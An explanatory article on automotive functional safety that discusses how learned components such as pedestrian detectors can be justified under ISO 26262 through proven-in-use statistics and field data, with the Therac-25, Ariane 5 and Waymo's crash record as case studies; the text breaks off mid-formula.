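# Proven-in-use arguments and equivalence-class testing for machine-learning components in cars

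## Why is a learned component hard to certify under the automotive standards?

Proven-in-use arguments and equivalence-class testing are two ways to justify trust in a machine part that nobody can check completely. In a proven-in-use argument, engineers infer from a long record of safe service that the part is safe enough to use again. In equivalence-class testing, they divide the possible inputs into groups that the part should treat alike, test a few inputs from each group, and assume the results hold for the rest. Both methods predate the current use of machine learning in cars, but car makers have a new reason to consider them because vehicle software increasingly contains learned components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual way of showing that automotive software is safe is poorly suited to such parts.

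A pedestrian detector is an example of a learned component that is hard to certify. A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road ahead, and a neural network, trained on many pictures in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians, returns the position of each pedestrian it detects. Ordinary code then works out whether the car is about to hit someone and, if so, applies the brakes. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake. If it reports a pedestrian where there is none, the car brakes hard and the driver behind may run into it. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed pedestrians but increases false detections. The detector also has to work in a wide range of places, weather and light, which *Scene Based Safety Functions for Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2013) lists as one of the basic requirements for such a system.

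### ISO 26262 in outline

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It appeared in 2011 as the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken.

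Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how likely people are to be in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm) and controllability (whether those involved could avert the harm). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least stringent, to D. Events that need no special safety measures are labeled QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

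Engineers then set a safety goal for each event with an ASIL. In ISO's example, the hazard is an airbag that inflates when it should not, and the goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. Engineers might meet that goal with two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close for the airbag to inflate. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012), written by engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, uses the goal "Unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented" for an emergency brake.

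The steps from goal to code follow the V model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, refining the safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, an architecture and finally individual units of code. They then work up the right side, testing the units, the assembled software and finally the whole system against the corresponding layer on the left. Each layer is the specification for the one below it, so engineers have to show that each step down only fills in detail, without contradicting the layer above or adding new behaviour.

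Finally, the maker assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reader should be able to trace the implemented software back to the hazard it guards against.

### Random failures and systematic faults

A random hardware failure, such as a cracked solder joint, comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and it can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or how the system is operated. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the usual definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that disturb a bit in memory.

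Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Given the same input and internal state, a program returns the same output every time, and if that output is wrong, it is wrong in every car running the same version. ISO 26262 therefore classes software faults as systematic and sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, with no permitted number of software failures per hour. Instead, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the standard relies on the principle that if developers work rigorously enough for the ASIL in question, the remaining risk will be acceptable. The paper counts 83 software methods in the standard, with recommendations that grow stronger as the ASIL rises.

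Like other software, a trained network with fixed weights repeats its errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a picture, it will miss the same pedestrian when given that picture again. Engineers can still quote a meaningful error rate for it, but the randomness comes from the traffic. The rate measures how often traffic produces pictures that the network gets wrong, so it can change when the car moves to a country with different streets and clothing, even if the software stays the same.

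### The missing specification

The V model requires developers to specify at every layer what the component should do. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for object recognition. Developers instead collect samples, choose a general-purpose model with adjustable parameters, and tune the parameters until the output fits the samples. This leaves a gap in the refinement from safety goal to software, because only the samples connect the two, and even thousands of hours of recorded driving contain a very small part of all possible driving situations.

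Below the gap, engineers can still verify that each artificial neuron computes what it should and that the learning algorithm is coded correctly, but neither result shows whether the car will brake for a person. A good fit to the samples also proves little. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. The line passes close to the samples, but no choice of slope would make it right elsewhere.

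Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, doubted that the missing specification can be written for a category such as "pedestrian". Such categories are hard to define by necessary and sufficient conditions, and people need examples as well as rules to understand them. A child on a scooter or someone bent double over an open car boot should count as a person to brake for, and a life-size figure on a poster should not, but no short rule sorts all such cases. Partial rules are possible. For example, if pedestrians are always less than nine feet tall, the maker can use that to filter out some false alarms, but not to decide which shapes below nine feet are people. Salay and colleagues also accept that a maker can state the top-level requirement ("identify pedestrians"), trace it to a hazard, and specify what kinds of data to collect. A gap remains between that requirement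 and the behaviour of the finished network.

A training set is an incomplete specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, whereas a training set may not even represent that set fairly, and the dangerous cases are often the rare ones. The position was the same in 2025, when the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* described the training examples as the component's specification and that specification as always incomplete. Safety then rests on the assumption that the network responds smoothly, so that an input between training examples gets a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying this assumption.

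Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 still applies to learned components by judging which of its verification and testing methods remain usable and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a component has no specification but people can read and understand its implementation, the usable methods carry about half the total weight in both verification and testing. If it has a specification but an unreadable implementation, they carry 97 per cent of the weight in testing but only 26 per cent in verification. The pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, and they did not score that combination.

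These figures also make the situation look somewhat better than it is, because a usable method may find nothing of interest. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, made that objection to an earlier count by the same group. Branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests have run, is an example. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, interviewed two functional-safety experts and concluded that existing tools can handle branch coverage for a neural network, but that the result is irrelevant; what matters is how far the output jumps when the input changes slightly.

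Conventional components have a milder form of the same problem. Airbag controllers recognise a crash by its acceleration, and in a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole had produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag. The specification was complete, and no coding error caused the incident. Spanfelner and colleagues, who describe the case, still see a difference between such components and learned ones. Engineers can study an acceleration-based model before they build anything and find out where it is ambiguous, but they can't do this for a model that is created only through training.

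### What "non-enumerable failure modes" means

ISO 26262 calls for analyses in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences of each. The detector's failures are easy to list at a coarse level. It can miss an object, raise a false alarm, or report an object in the wrong position. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists seven generic failure modes for whole vehicle functions, including omission, excess, and acting too late or too soon.

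No one can show that a list of the conditions that make a learned component fail is complete, so its failure modes are called non-enumerable.

The definition concerns whether engineers can prove that they have identified every relevant condition. It can apply even when the conditions are finite in number and engineers know some of them. A camera of fixed resolution, for example, can produce only finitely many different pictures, though far too many to test. Radlak and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,470 separate hazards that could affect computer vision. Each entry suggests a useful test, but there is no proof that the catalogue is complete.

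More entries are likely. A network can depend on features that no engineer would think of listing. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. New things also keep appearing on the road, even within the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the function. A maker can add a second detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, but its measured accuracy holds only if the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those the car will later encounter, and nobody can check that before deployment.

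Salay and colleagues see less of a problem with failure analysis. They grant that learned software has its own kinds of fault, for instance in the network's topology or the training set. But they argue that such faults can only raise the error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of programmed software have the same form, so they conclude that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the existing recommendations apply.

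This is right about the coarse modes, but it doesn't account for the words "for some input". An engineer needs to know which inputs cause a failure, because that determines how often it will happen, whether another sensor is likely to fail at the same moment, and what to repair. In programmed code, the engineer can usually trace a wrong output to a statement, work out what else reaches that statement, and correct it. The specification also supplies a set of cases with a right answer for each, so completeness can be judged against that set. Both are harder with large programs, so the difference is partly one of degree, but the detector offers neither aid. A missed pedestrian leads back to a mass of weights, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model. Salay and colleagues themselves warn that the new model may differ greatly in structure from the old one, so engineers can hardly reuse parts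 of an earlier safety assessment.

They would still allow learned components in cars. For functions that nobody can specify fully, they would relax the demand for a complete specification. At high ASILs, they would require safeguards around the network, such as several recognisers trained on different data, whose disagreement would reveal a failure. This catches errors that the recognisers do not share, but how many they do share again depends on conditions, such as low sun.

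### Component, function and vehicle

The word "certify" can refer to three different decisions. An assessor certifies a component by confirming that one separable part, here the detector, meets the requirements its developers set for it. Assessing a function covers everything from the camera to the brakes, which ISO treats as an "item". At this level, a component failure is only a fault, and the function may still behave safely if, for example, a radar detects a person the camera missed. A public authority approves a vehicle by deciding whether that type of car may go on the road.

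Evidence that supports one decision may not support another. A braking function's excellent record is weak evidence about its detector if the function relied mostly on radar. A detector with a modest miss rate may be acceptable in a function that has a second sensor but unacceptable in one that does not.

There was also a dispute about whether ISO 26262 should cover a failure to detect a pedestrian, since every part of the system may be working as built. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to cover such performance insufficiencies, arguing that airbags and stability control have them too and that a standard without them would be largely useless. That edition, published in 2018, excluded nominal performance. ISO 21448 separately covers harm that arises without a fault, from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds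 guidance on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

Neither document can supply a definition of "pedestrian". Spanfelner and colleagues had already accepted that rigorous proof is impossible here and that the maker must show statistically that the remaining risk is small enough. They sketched two ways to do so. The maker could run the complete system on enough real data to calculate a failure rate, or could identify the factors that disturb the sensor and test combinations of them, leaving out combinations that are rare enough. The two older methods are broadly similar. A maker using a proven-in-use argument hopes to show that dangerous failures are rare, without having to know their causes, from the hours, distance and incidents logged over a long period of service. In equivalence-class testing, the maker hopes to show that a finite set of tests covers every kind of situation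 the detector will meet.

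## What does a proven-in-use argument require?

Clause 14 of ISO 26262 Part 8 sets the rules for proven-in-use arguments, and ISO still lists the 2018 edition of that part as the published one. The clause mainly helps makers who want to carry older products over into new cars. *Toward the application of ISO 26262 for real-life embedded mechatronic systems* (Astruc and Becker, 2010) explained why they need it while the first edition was still a draft. Systems already on the road are outside the standard, but a new application derived from one must comply, and some of the required documents will probably not exist. The maker can write them afterwards, which takes a lot of work, or use field data to show that the old system is good enough.

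A maker who shows this earns "proven in use credit", which replaces the corresponding steps of development. The credit covers only the reused product, which the clause calls the candidate. *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014) lists the work that remains under the clause's first edition. The maker still has to integrate the candidate into the new system and test it there, validate the safety of the whole function, and put the result through the usual reviews and audits. A pedestrian detector with a spotless record in one model of car would still need testing as part of the next model's braking function.

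### The candidate, its changes and its field data

The maker begins by defining the candidate, which can be a whole vehicle function or a part of one. The description has to identify the candidate and its internal elements, state its fit, form and function, and list the safety requirements and ASILs that applied in its earlier use. For the planned use, the maker needs a specification, the safety goals with their ASILs, the operating modes and interfaces, and the situations the candidate can be expected to meet. The description of a pedestrian detector should include the network's weights, the camera, the image processing and the score above which the software accepts a detection, because they all affect which pedestrians the car detects.

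A proven-in-use argument also requires a specification, but a less demanding one. To count incidents, engineers must decide whether the detector was wrong on each recorded occasion and whether the error could have violated a safety goal. They can usually tell whether a picture contains a person, even though nobody can write a rule that covers every picture. This is a large part of the method's appeal for learned components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) includes proven in use among five concepts for bringing such components into line with the functional-safety standards.

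The maker next analyses changes, which the 2018 edition calls modifications. The first edition lists changes to the candidate's design, implementation, configuration or calibration data, and environment. A change of environment counts even if the candidate stays the same, for instance when a maker moves a camera from a low car to a tall van. If the candidate is a whole function, the maker analyses the impact of the changes and repeats the development steps they affect. If it is a part going into a different function, the maker puts the changes through formal change management. A maker who alters the candidate for an unrelated reason after its service period has to show that the proven-in-use status still holds. Retraining the network is such a change, and Morikawa and Matsubara hold that the whole system needs validating again afterwards.

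The argument also needs field data. The maker has to show that it kept the candidate under configuration and change management during and after its service, since otherwise nobody can tell which version produced which hours. The service period is the sum of the observation times of all identical specimens. Only specimens observed for longer than a car's average yearly operating time count, so a maker can't build up the hours from a huge number of cars driven for a week each.

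The maker compares these hours with the observable incidents. Astruc and Becker define these as failures that are reported to the manufacturer, that the candidate caused, and that had the potential to violate a safety goal. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the failure counts as an incident even though nobody was hurt, provided somebody reports it.

### The limits and the service periods

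The candidate's incident rate has to stay below a limit for every safety goal the candidate affects. The limit depends on the ASIL, and a candidate with no assigned ASIL has to meet the limit for ASIL D.

| ASIL | Incident rate must be below (per hour) | Incident-free hours for full credit | Incident-free hours for provisional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ |
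| B | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁶ |

The limits and the hours for full credit come from the first edition, as given by Lisner and colleagues, and assume a confidence level of 70 per cent. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an article on the website of the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2018 edition keeps that confidence level. The formula it reproduces from that edition gives 12 million hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷, which agrees with the older table.

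A maker with good data but not yet enough can claim provisional credit. While the credit is provisional, the permitted incident rate is three times higher, which cuts the required hours to a third. If an incident occurs during this time, the maker must either return to the stricter limit or identify the cause completely, remove it, and record the evidence in the safety case. If the failure rate varies over time, the maker must compensate with endurance tests or a longer observation period.

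These limits are an exception, because the standard does not normally set numerical targets for software. In clause 14, a single rate covers both random and systematic failures, as Analog Devices points out, so software can receive credit for a measured number of failures per hour.

### Where the hours come from

The periods follow from the assumption that incidents occur independently at a constant average rate r per hour. The number of incidents in T hours then has a Poisson distribution, so the probability of no incidents is e^(−rT).

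Engineers want a clean record long enough that it would be unlikely if the true rate were as high as the limit. At a confidence level C, "unlikely" means a probability of no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

With C = 0.7 the numerator is −ln(0.3), or 1.204. Dividing by the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁹ gives 1.2 × 10⁹ hours, which is about 137,000 years of continuous operation.

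A record with incidents in it can still pass if it is longer. For f incidents, engineers look for the T at which the probability of f or fewer incidents falls to 1 − C. That probability is a sum of Poisson terms, and the chi-square distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate, provides the solution:

T = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / (2r)

χ²(C; 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. With no incidents it is 2.41 at 70 per cent, and half of that is again 1.2. With one incident it is 4.88, so the requirement for ASIL D rises to 2.4 × 10⁹ hours. With two it is 7.23, which gives 3.6 × 10⁹ hours. Each further incident adds roughly 1.2 billion hours to the requirement.

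Analog Devices reports that some engineers object to counting incidents in this way because they regard any systematic failure as unacceptable. They would have the maker fix the cause and start again from zero. Analog Devices sees many problems with this view, one being that a field report often doesn't show whether the failure was systematic or random. The objection does have some force for software, since all software faults are systematic.

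A confidence level of 70 per cent is fairly lenient. A component whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30 per cent chance of completing the required period without an incident and passing. At twice the limit it would still pass 9 per cent of the time, and at three times the limit a little under 3 per cent. The confidence level describes how often a component at the limit would pass. The probability that a component which has passed is safe also depends on how good it was likely to be before its record was examined.

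### How long would a fleet need?

Astruc and Becker assume that a car operates for 396 hours a year, so a million cars accumulate about 400 million hours annually and need three years to reach the 1.2 × 10⁹ incident-free hours required for ASIL D. This assumes that all of them are on the road from the first day with the same version. In their more realistic case, a supplier delivers 40,000 parts a month, and qualifying for ASIL D takes 44 months without an incident and 61 months with one.

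A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 12 hours a day collects only about 4.4 million hours a year. At that rate, it would need over 270 years for ASIL D, 27 for ASIL B or C, and a little under three for ASIL A. Each robotaxi drives far more hours than a private car, but the fleet is too small for that to matter much.

The method therefore suits parts that a supplier makes in very large numbers and then does not change. If a carmaker replaced the software in a million cars every year, each version would run for about 400 million hours in total. That is just about enough for provisional credit at ASIL D, but the version would reach it only when it was due to be replaced.

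### What do other standards ask for?

IEC 61508, the standard on which ISO 26262 is based, offers proven in use as "route 2S", an alternative to developing the product according to the standard ("route 1S"). It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Its statistical annex uses the same formula as ISO 26262, but with confidence levels of 95 and 99 per cent. For SIL 2, Analog Devices derives 30 million incident-free hours at 95 per cent and 46 million at 99 per cent, while ISO 26262 requires 12 million for the same rate of 10⁻⁷. If the car industry had adopted the higher confidence levels for ASIL D, the million cars would need seven and a half or eleven and a half years instead of three.

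According to the article, ISO 26262 gives little justification for its numbers. Seventy per cent is not an outlandish choice, though. Some clauses of IEC 61508 require reliability data at 70 or 90 per cent confidence, as Analog Devices' *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions* mentions, but that standard's proven-in-use table does not.

Published figures for the operating hours needed under IEC 61508 can differ by a factor of ten because each SIL covers a range of failure rates. *The Math Behind Proven in Use* uses the strict end of the range, which for SIL 1 would give 3 million hours at 95 per cent confidence. Schäbe and Braband (2015) give 300,000 hours for SIL 1 in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. Their figure fits the lenient end, which the book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* puts at one dangerous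 failure in 100,000 operating hours.

IEC 61508 also has a separate scale for functions needed less than once a year. It counts demands, the occasions on which the function had to act, instead of hours. The conversion assumes one demand in a year of about 10,000 hours, so 30 million hours become 3,000 demands. ISO 26262 has no such scale. The choice between demands and hours matters for an emergency brake, because a night on an empty motorway adds hours to the record without testing whether the detector can find a pedestrian. Hours are a better measure for false alarms, which can happen at any time.

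Other requirements of IEC 61508 still apply after a proven-in-use claim succeeds. Omron, an industrial automation manufacturer, lists the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of dangerous random hardware failures, and the rules on how the system must behave when it detects a fault. Any difference between the old and new conditions of use requires further analysis and testing.

The European railway-signalling standard EN 50129 has a much simpler requirement. Schäbe and Braband quote its recommendation for SIL 3 and 4, the two highest levels, which is a million operating hours and at least two years of experience with different equipment, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. They note that the standard does not explain this further. A million incident-free hours would support only a claim that the incident rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour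 at 95 per cent confidence, which is in the range for SIL 1, so the recommendation makes sense only as a supplement to other evidence. A fleet of a million cars would reach that total if each car drove for one hour.

### Why treat software failures as random?

All these calculations treat incidents as random events, although software repeats the same error whenever the same conditions recur. The randomness has to come from the inputs or from hardware faults. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes this view as widespread. Schäbe and Braband develop it into a mathematical argument for the Poisson distribution.

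They model software as a fixed mapping from all the inputs it has received so far to its next output. Some input histories lead to a correct output and others to an incorrect one, and in a well-tested product the incorrect set is tiny. The software's surroundings determine which history occurs, and as long as they vary irregularly, the software enters the incorrect set at irregular and widely spaced moments.

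Schäbe and Braband then count the failures from each fault over time and add the counts together. The times between failures from one fault can follow almost any distribution. A theorem published by Grigelionis in 1963 shows that the total still approaches a Poisson process with a constant rate if there are many independent sources and each contributes very little. This resembles the central limit theorem, in which the sum of many small independent quantities approaches a bell curve whatever their individual distributions. Another model, in which software modules pass control to one another and occasionally fail, leads to the same limit.

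The theorem justifies the formula e^(−rT) but doesn't give the value of r, which has to come from the service record. It also applies in the limit of very many faults, whereas a mature product may have only a few left. Schäbe and Braband expect the result to hold approximately for such a product too, because rare and random visits to the incorrect set usually have the right distribution even without many faults. The result doesn't hold when running time triggers a fault. If a counter overflows after a car has run for 2,000 hours, for example, a million cars could log more than a billion hours without an incident and then all fail within the next few years. Analog Devices raises the same doubt when it asks whether 1,000 units running for 1,000 hours are equivalent to one unit running for a million.

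For the argument to apply, several conditions have to hold at least approximately:

- The environment must be stationary, so that the chance of triggering a fault doesn't drift over time, and it must be representative of the use for which the maker is claiming credit.
- The product must stay the same. Schäbe and Braband say that after a bug fix engineers usually have to regard it as a different component.
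- Every failure must be observable, and someone must record it. Analog Devices lists several ways in which this goes wrong. A redundant system can hide the failure of one of its parts, people don't report failures with minor consequences, and users are accustomed to glitches that vanish before anyone can reproduce them.
- The maker must record all operating time, including when a unit goes out of service. Dividing incidents by the number of units shipped would make a product look safer than it is if some of them are sitting in a warehouse as spares.

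Schäbe and Braband regard these as the ordinary requirements for a good statistical sample. They would like standards committees to keep the rules to this minimum and leave assessors to check that a given product meets them, though they concede that checking may not be easy.

### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

Schäbe and Braband test the conditions on two well-known failures. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband imagine an engineer making a proven-in-use argument for it on 2 June 1985, the day before the first incident. They had no usage figures for the eleven machines, so they assumed about 50,000 treatments up to that date and counted each as an hour of flawless operation. Even on this generous assumption, the total falls far short of the 300,000 hours they require for SIL 1. If the true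 failure rate had been exactly at the SIL 1 limit of one in 100,000 hours, there would still have been a 61 per cent chance of no failures in that time, so the clean record was hardly evidence of safety. On the same assumptions, the hours had doubled by January 1987 and there had been six failures, or about one every 17,000 hours.

Schäbe and Braband describe two faults behind the incidents, both present from the start. In one, the program set a flag by adding one to it instead of giving it a fixed value, so the flag occasionally overflowed to zero and the program skipped its safety checks. To an outsider these failures would have looked random, much as the Poisson argument requires. The other fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Typing that fast took practice, so the trigger probably became more common as operators gained experience.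 If so, the environment was not stationary even though the machine and its program were unchanged, and early service would have understated the later risk.

Ariane 5 did not meet the condition that the environment be representative. Its designers reused a complete subsystem from Ariane 4, including the software of the inertial reference platform, which tracks the rocket's position and velocity. To save computing time, the original programmers had protected four variables against data conversion errors and left three others unprotected, because they thought these were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different flight path with greater horizontal acceleration, and on its test flight on 4 June 1996 one of the unprotected values caused a conversion error. The back-up and primary computers both crashed because they ran the same software,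 and the autopilot treated their diagnostic output as flight data. According to Schäbe and Braband, the project had reduced its testing because of a qualitative proven-in-use argument.

They credit the component with 116 error-free missions of one hour each, which is far too few for any SIL. That number is also too high for a decision made before June 1996, because Ariane 4 flew until 2003. A longer record would not have helped, because the value stayed within its range on Ariane 4. A million hours of flight would have given an accurate and very low incident rate for Ariane 4, but that rate would not have applied to Ariane 5.

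In clause 14's terms, the engineers could have caught the mistake in the analysis of changes. They knew that the new rocket would fly differently, and by reading the code they could have found which variables depended on the flight path and what range of values each could hold. A manufacturer that moves a pedestrian detector to another country knows that the streets will look different, but it has no comparable line of code that would show which differences matter.

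## How much safe driving would be enough?

If a carmaker freezes its software, drives only in conditions that match future use, and records every failure, it meets the statistical conditions for a proven-in-use argument. The level of safety it can claim still depends on how far the cars have driven, what failures occurred, and how good the software was likely to be at the start.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

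Engineers met this problem in civil aviation before they met it in cars. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini called such requirements "ultra-high" in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993) and argued that nobody can confirm them by watching the system run. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini restate the difficulty in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). A system can be worse than required and still good enough to pass any feasible test. The zero-incident formula requires three billion incident-free hours for 95 per cent confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

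A short Bayesian calculation gives another view of the limit. Imagine an engineer who has no opinion about the failure rate r and treats every value as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability of each rate is proportional to e^(−rT). Averaging over all the rates gives the probability P of another S hours without a failure:

P = T / (T + S)

A clean record of T hours therefore supports only an even chance that the next T hours will be clean too. For a 90 per cent chance, the clean record must be nine times as long as the period it predicts, and for 99 per cent, 99 times as long. Products usually spend far longer in service than in testing, so a clean test record usually can't support either level of confidence. This is why Littlewood and Strigini held that confidence about a long future must come mostly from what engineers knew before the test began.

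Regulators differ on whether they require statistical evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities do not ask for statistical proof about design faults and accept evidence that the developers followed good practice, much as ISO 26262 does for software. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a single protection system in a nuclear plant usually has a moderate reliability target, with other layers of defence behind it.

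### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). That is equivalent to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years (Strigini, 2021). At the 70 per cent confidence level of ISO 26262, the distance would fall to 110 million miles.

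Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes much more driving. For a car that is 20 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate about five billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. Chance alone makes a count of 43 vary by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just wide enough for 95 per cent confidence. Over a tenth of the distance, the expected counts would be about five and four, which are too close to tell apart.

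Kalra and Paddock estimated how far test cars would have to drive before deployment for anyone to rely on the results. Test fleets were tiny by this standard at the time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) mentions that Google had presented 1.4 million miles of road testing in evidence to the US Congress, which is about half of one per cent of the distance required.

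### What had fleets shown by late 2026?

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total was just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million miles in July. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. That is a little less than the 12 million incident-free hours that ISO 26262 requires for ASIL A, and about one per cent of the requirement for ASIL D.

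Waymo's total of 271 million miles does not settle whether its taxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none, so even a perfect record would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With one death the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis that mostly use city streets, because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them as a separate category.

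Less severe crashes happen more often, and the record for them is much stronger. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
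| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 79 | about 436 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The top row is based on only three crashes, but even the upper 95 per cent limit on the expected number, just under eight, is only 13 per cent of the benchmark. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, which led to 88 injury cases against a benchmark of 169.

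Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded areas have more crashes per mile. It counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. It raises the human figure in the "any reported injury" row to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for airbags or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage. Night driving is riskier, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

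The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the larger number. Using the smaller one would make the fleet look almost twice as bad.

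Most of these figures come from Waymo itself. The method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues that covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives that paper's main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, so the newer totals follow the same pattern. Waymo publishes the data behind those totals, and the underlying crash reports go to the federal safety regulator.

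The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four areas, although in Austin the taxis did worse than people. Waymo's own table shows Austin 84 per cent below the benchmark for injuries. The two results need not conflict, because they cover different years and the institute included crashes without injuries.

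More driving would not show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of the most trivial collisions than human drivers do. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, and in 41 per cent of its reported crashes between vehicles or with fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. People rarely report such bumps to the police, and Waymo says nobody can estimate a comparable human rate with much certainty.

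The mileage therefore supports the claim that these taxis have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers in the same places. It does not yet support a claim about deaths, and it does not cover roads the taxis haven't used. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's totals also pool every software version since the service began. Waymo says it decides whether its cars are "safe enough" in a safety case before each release, and uses the road data afterwards as a check.

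### From the vehicle to the detector

A maker who wants to reuse a pedestrian detector needs its failure rate, and a vehicle's crash rate does not provide one. A typical driverless car combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the camera misses someone, another sensor may find them, or the person may step back. The rate of pedestrian injuries due to missed detections is a product of three quantities:

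injuries per mile = (encounters that require braking per mile) × (share the detector misses) × (share of misses that nothing else puts right)

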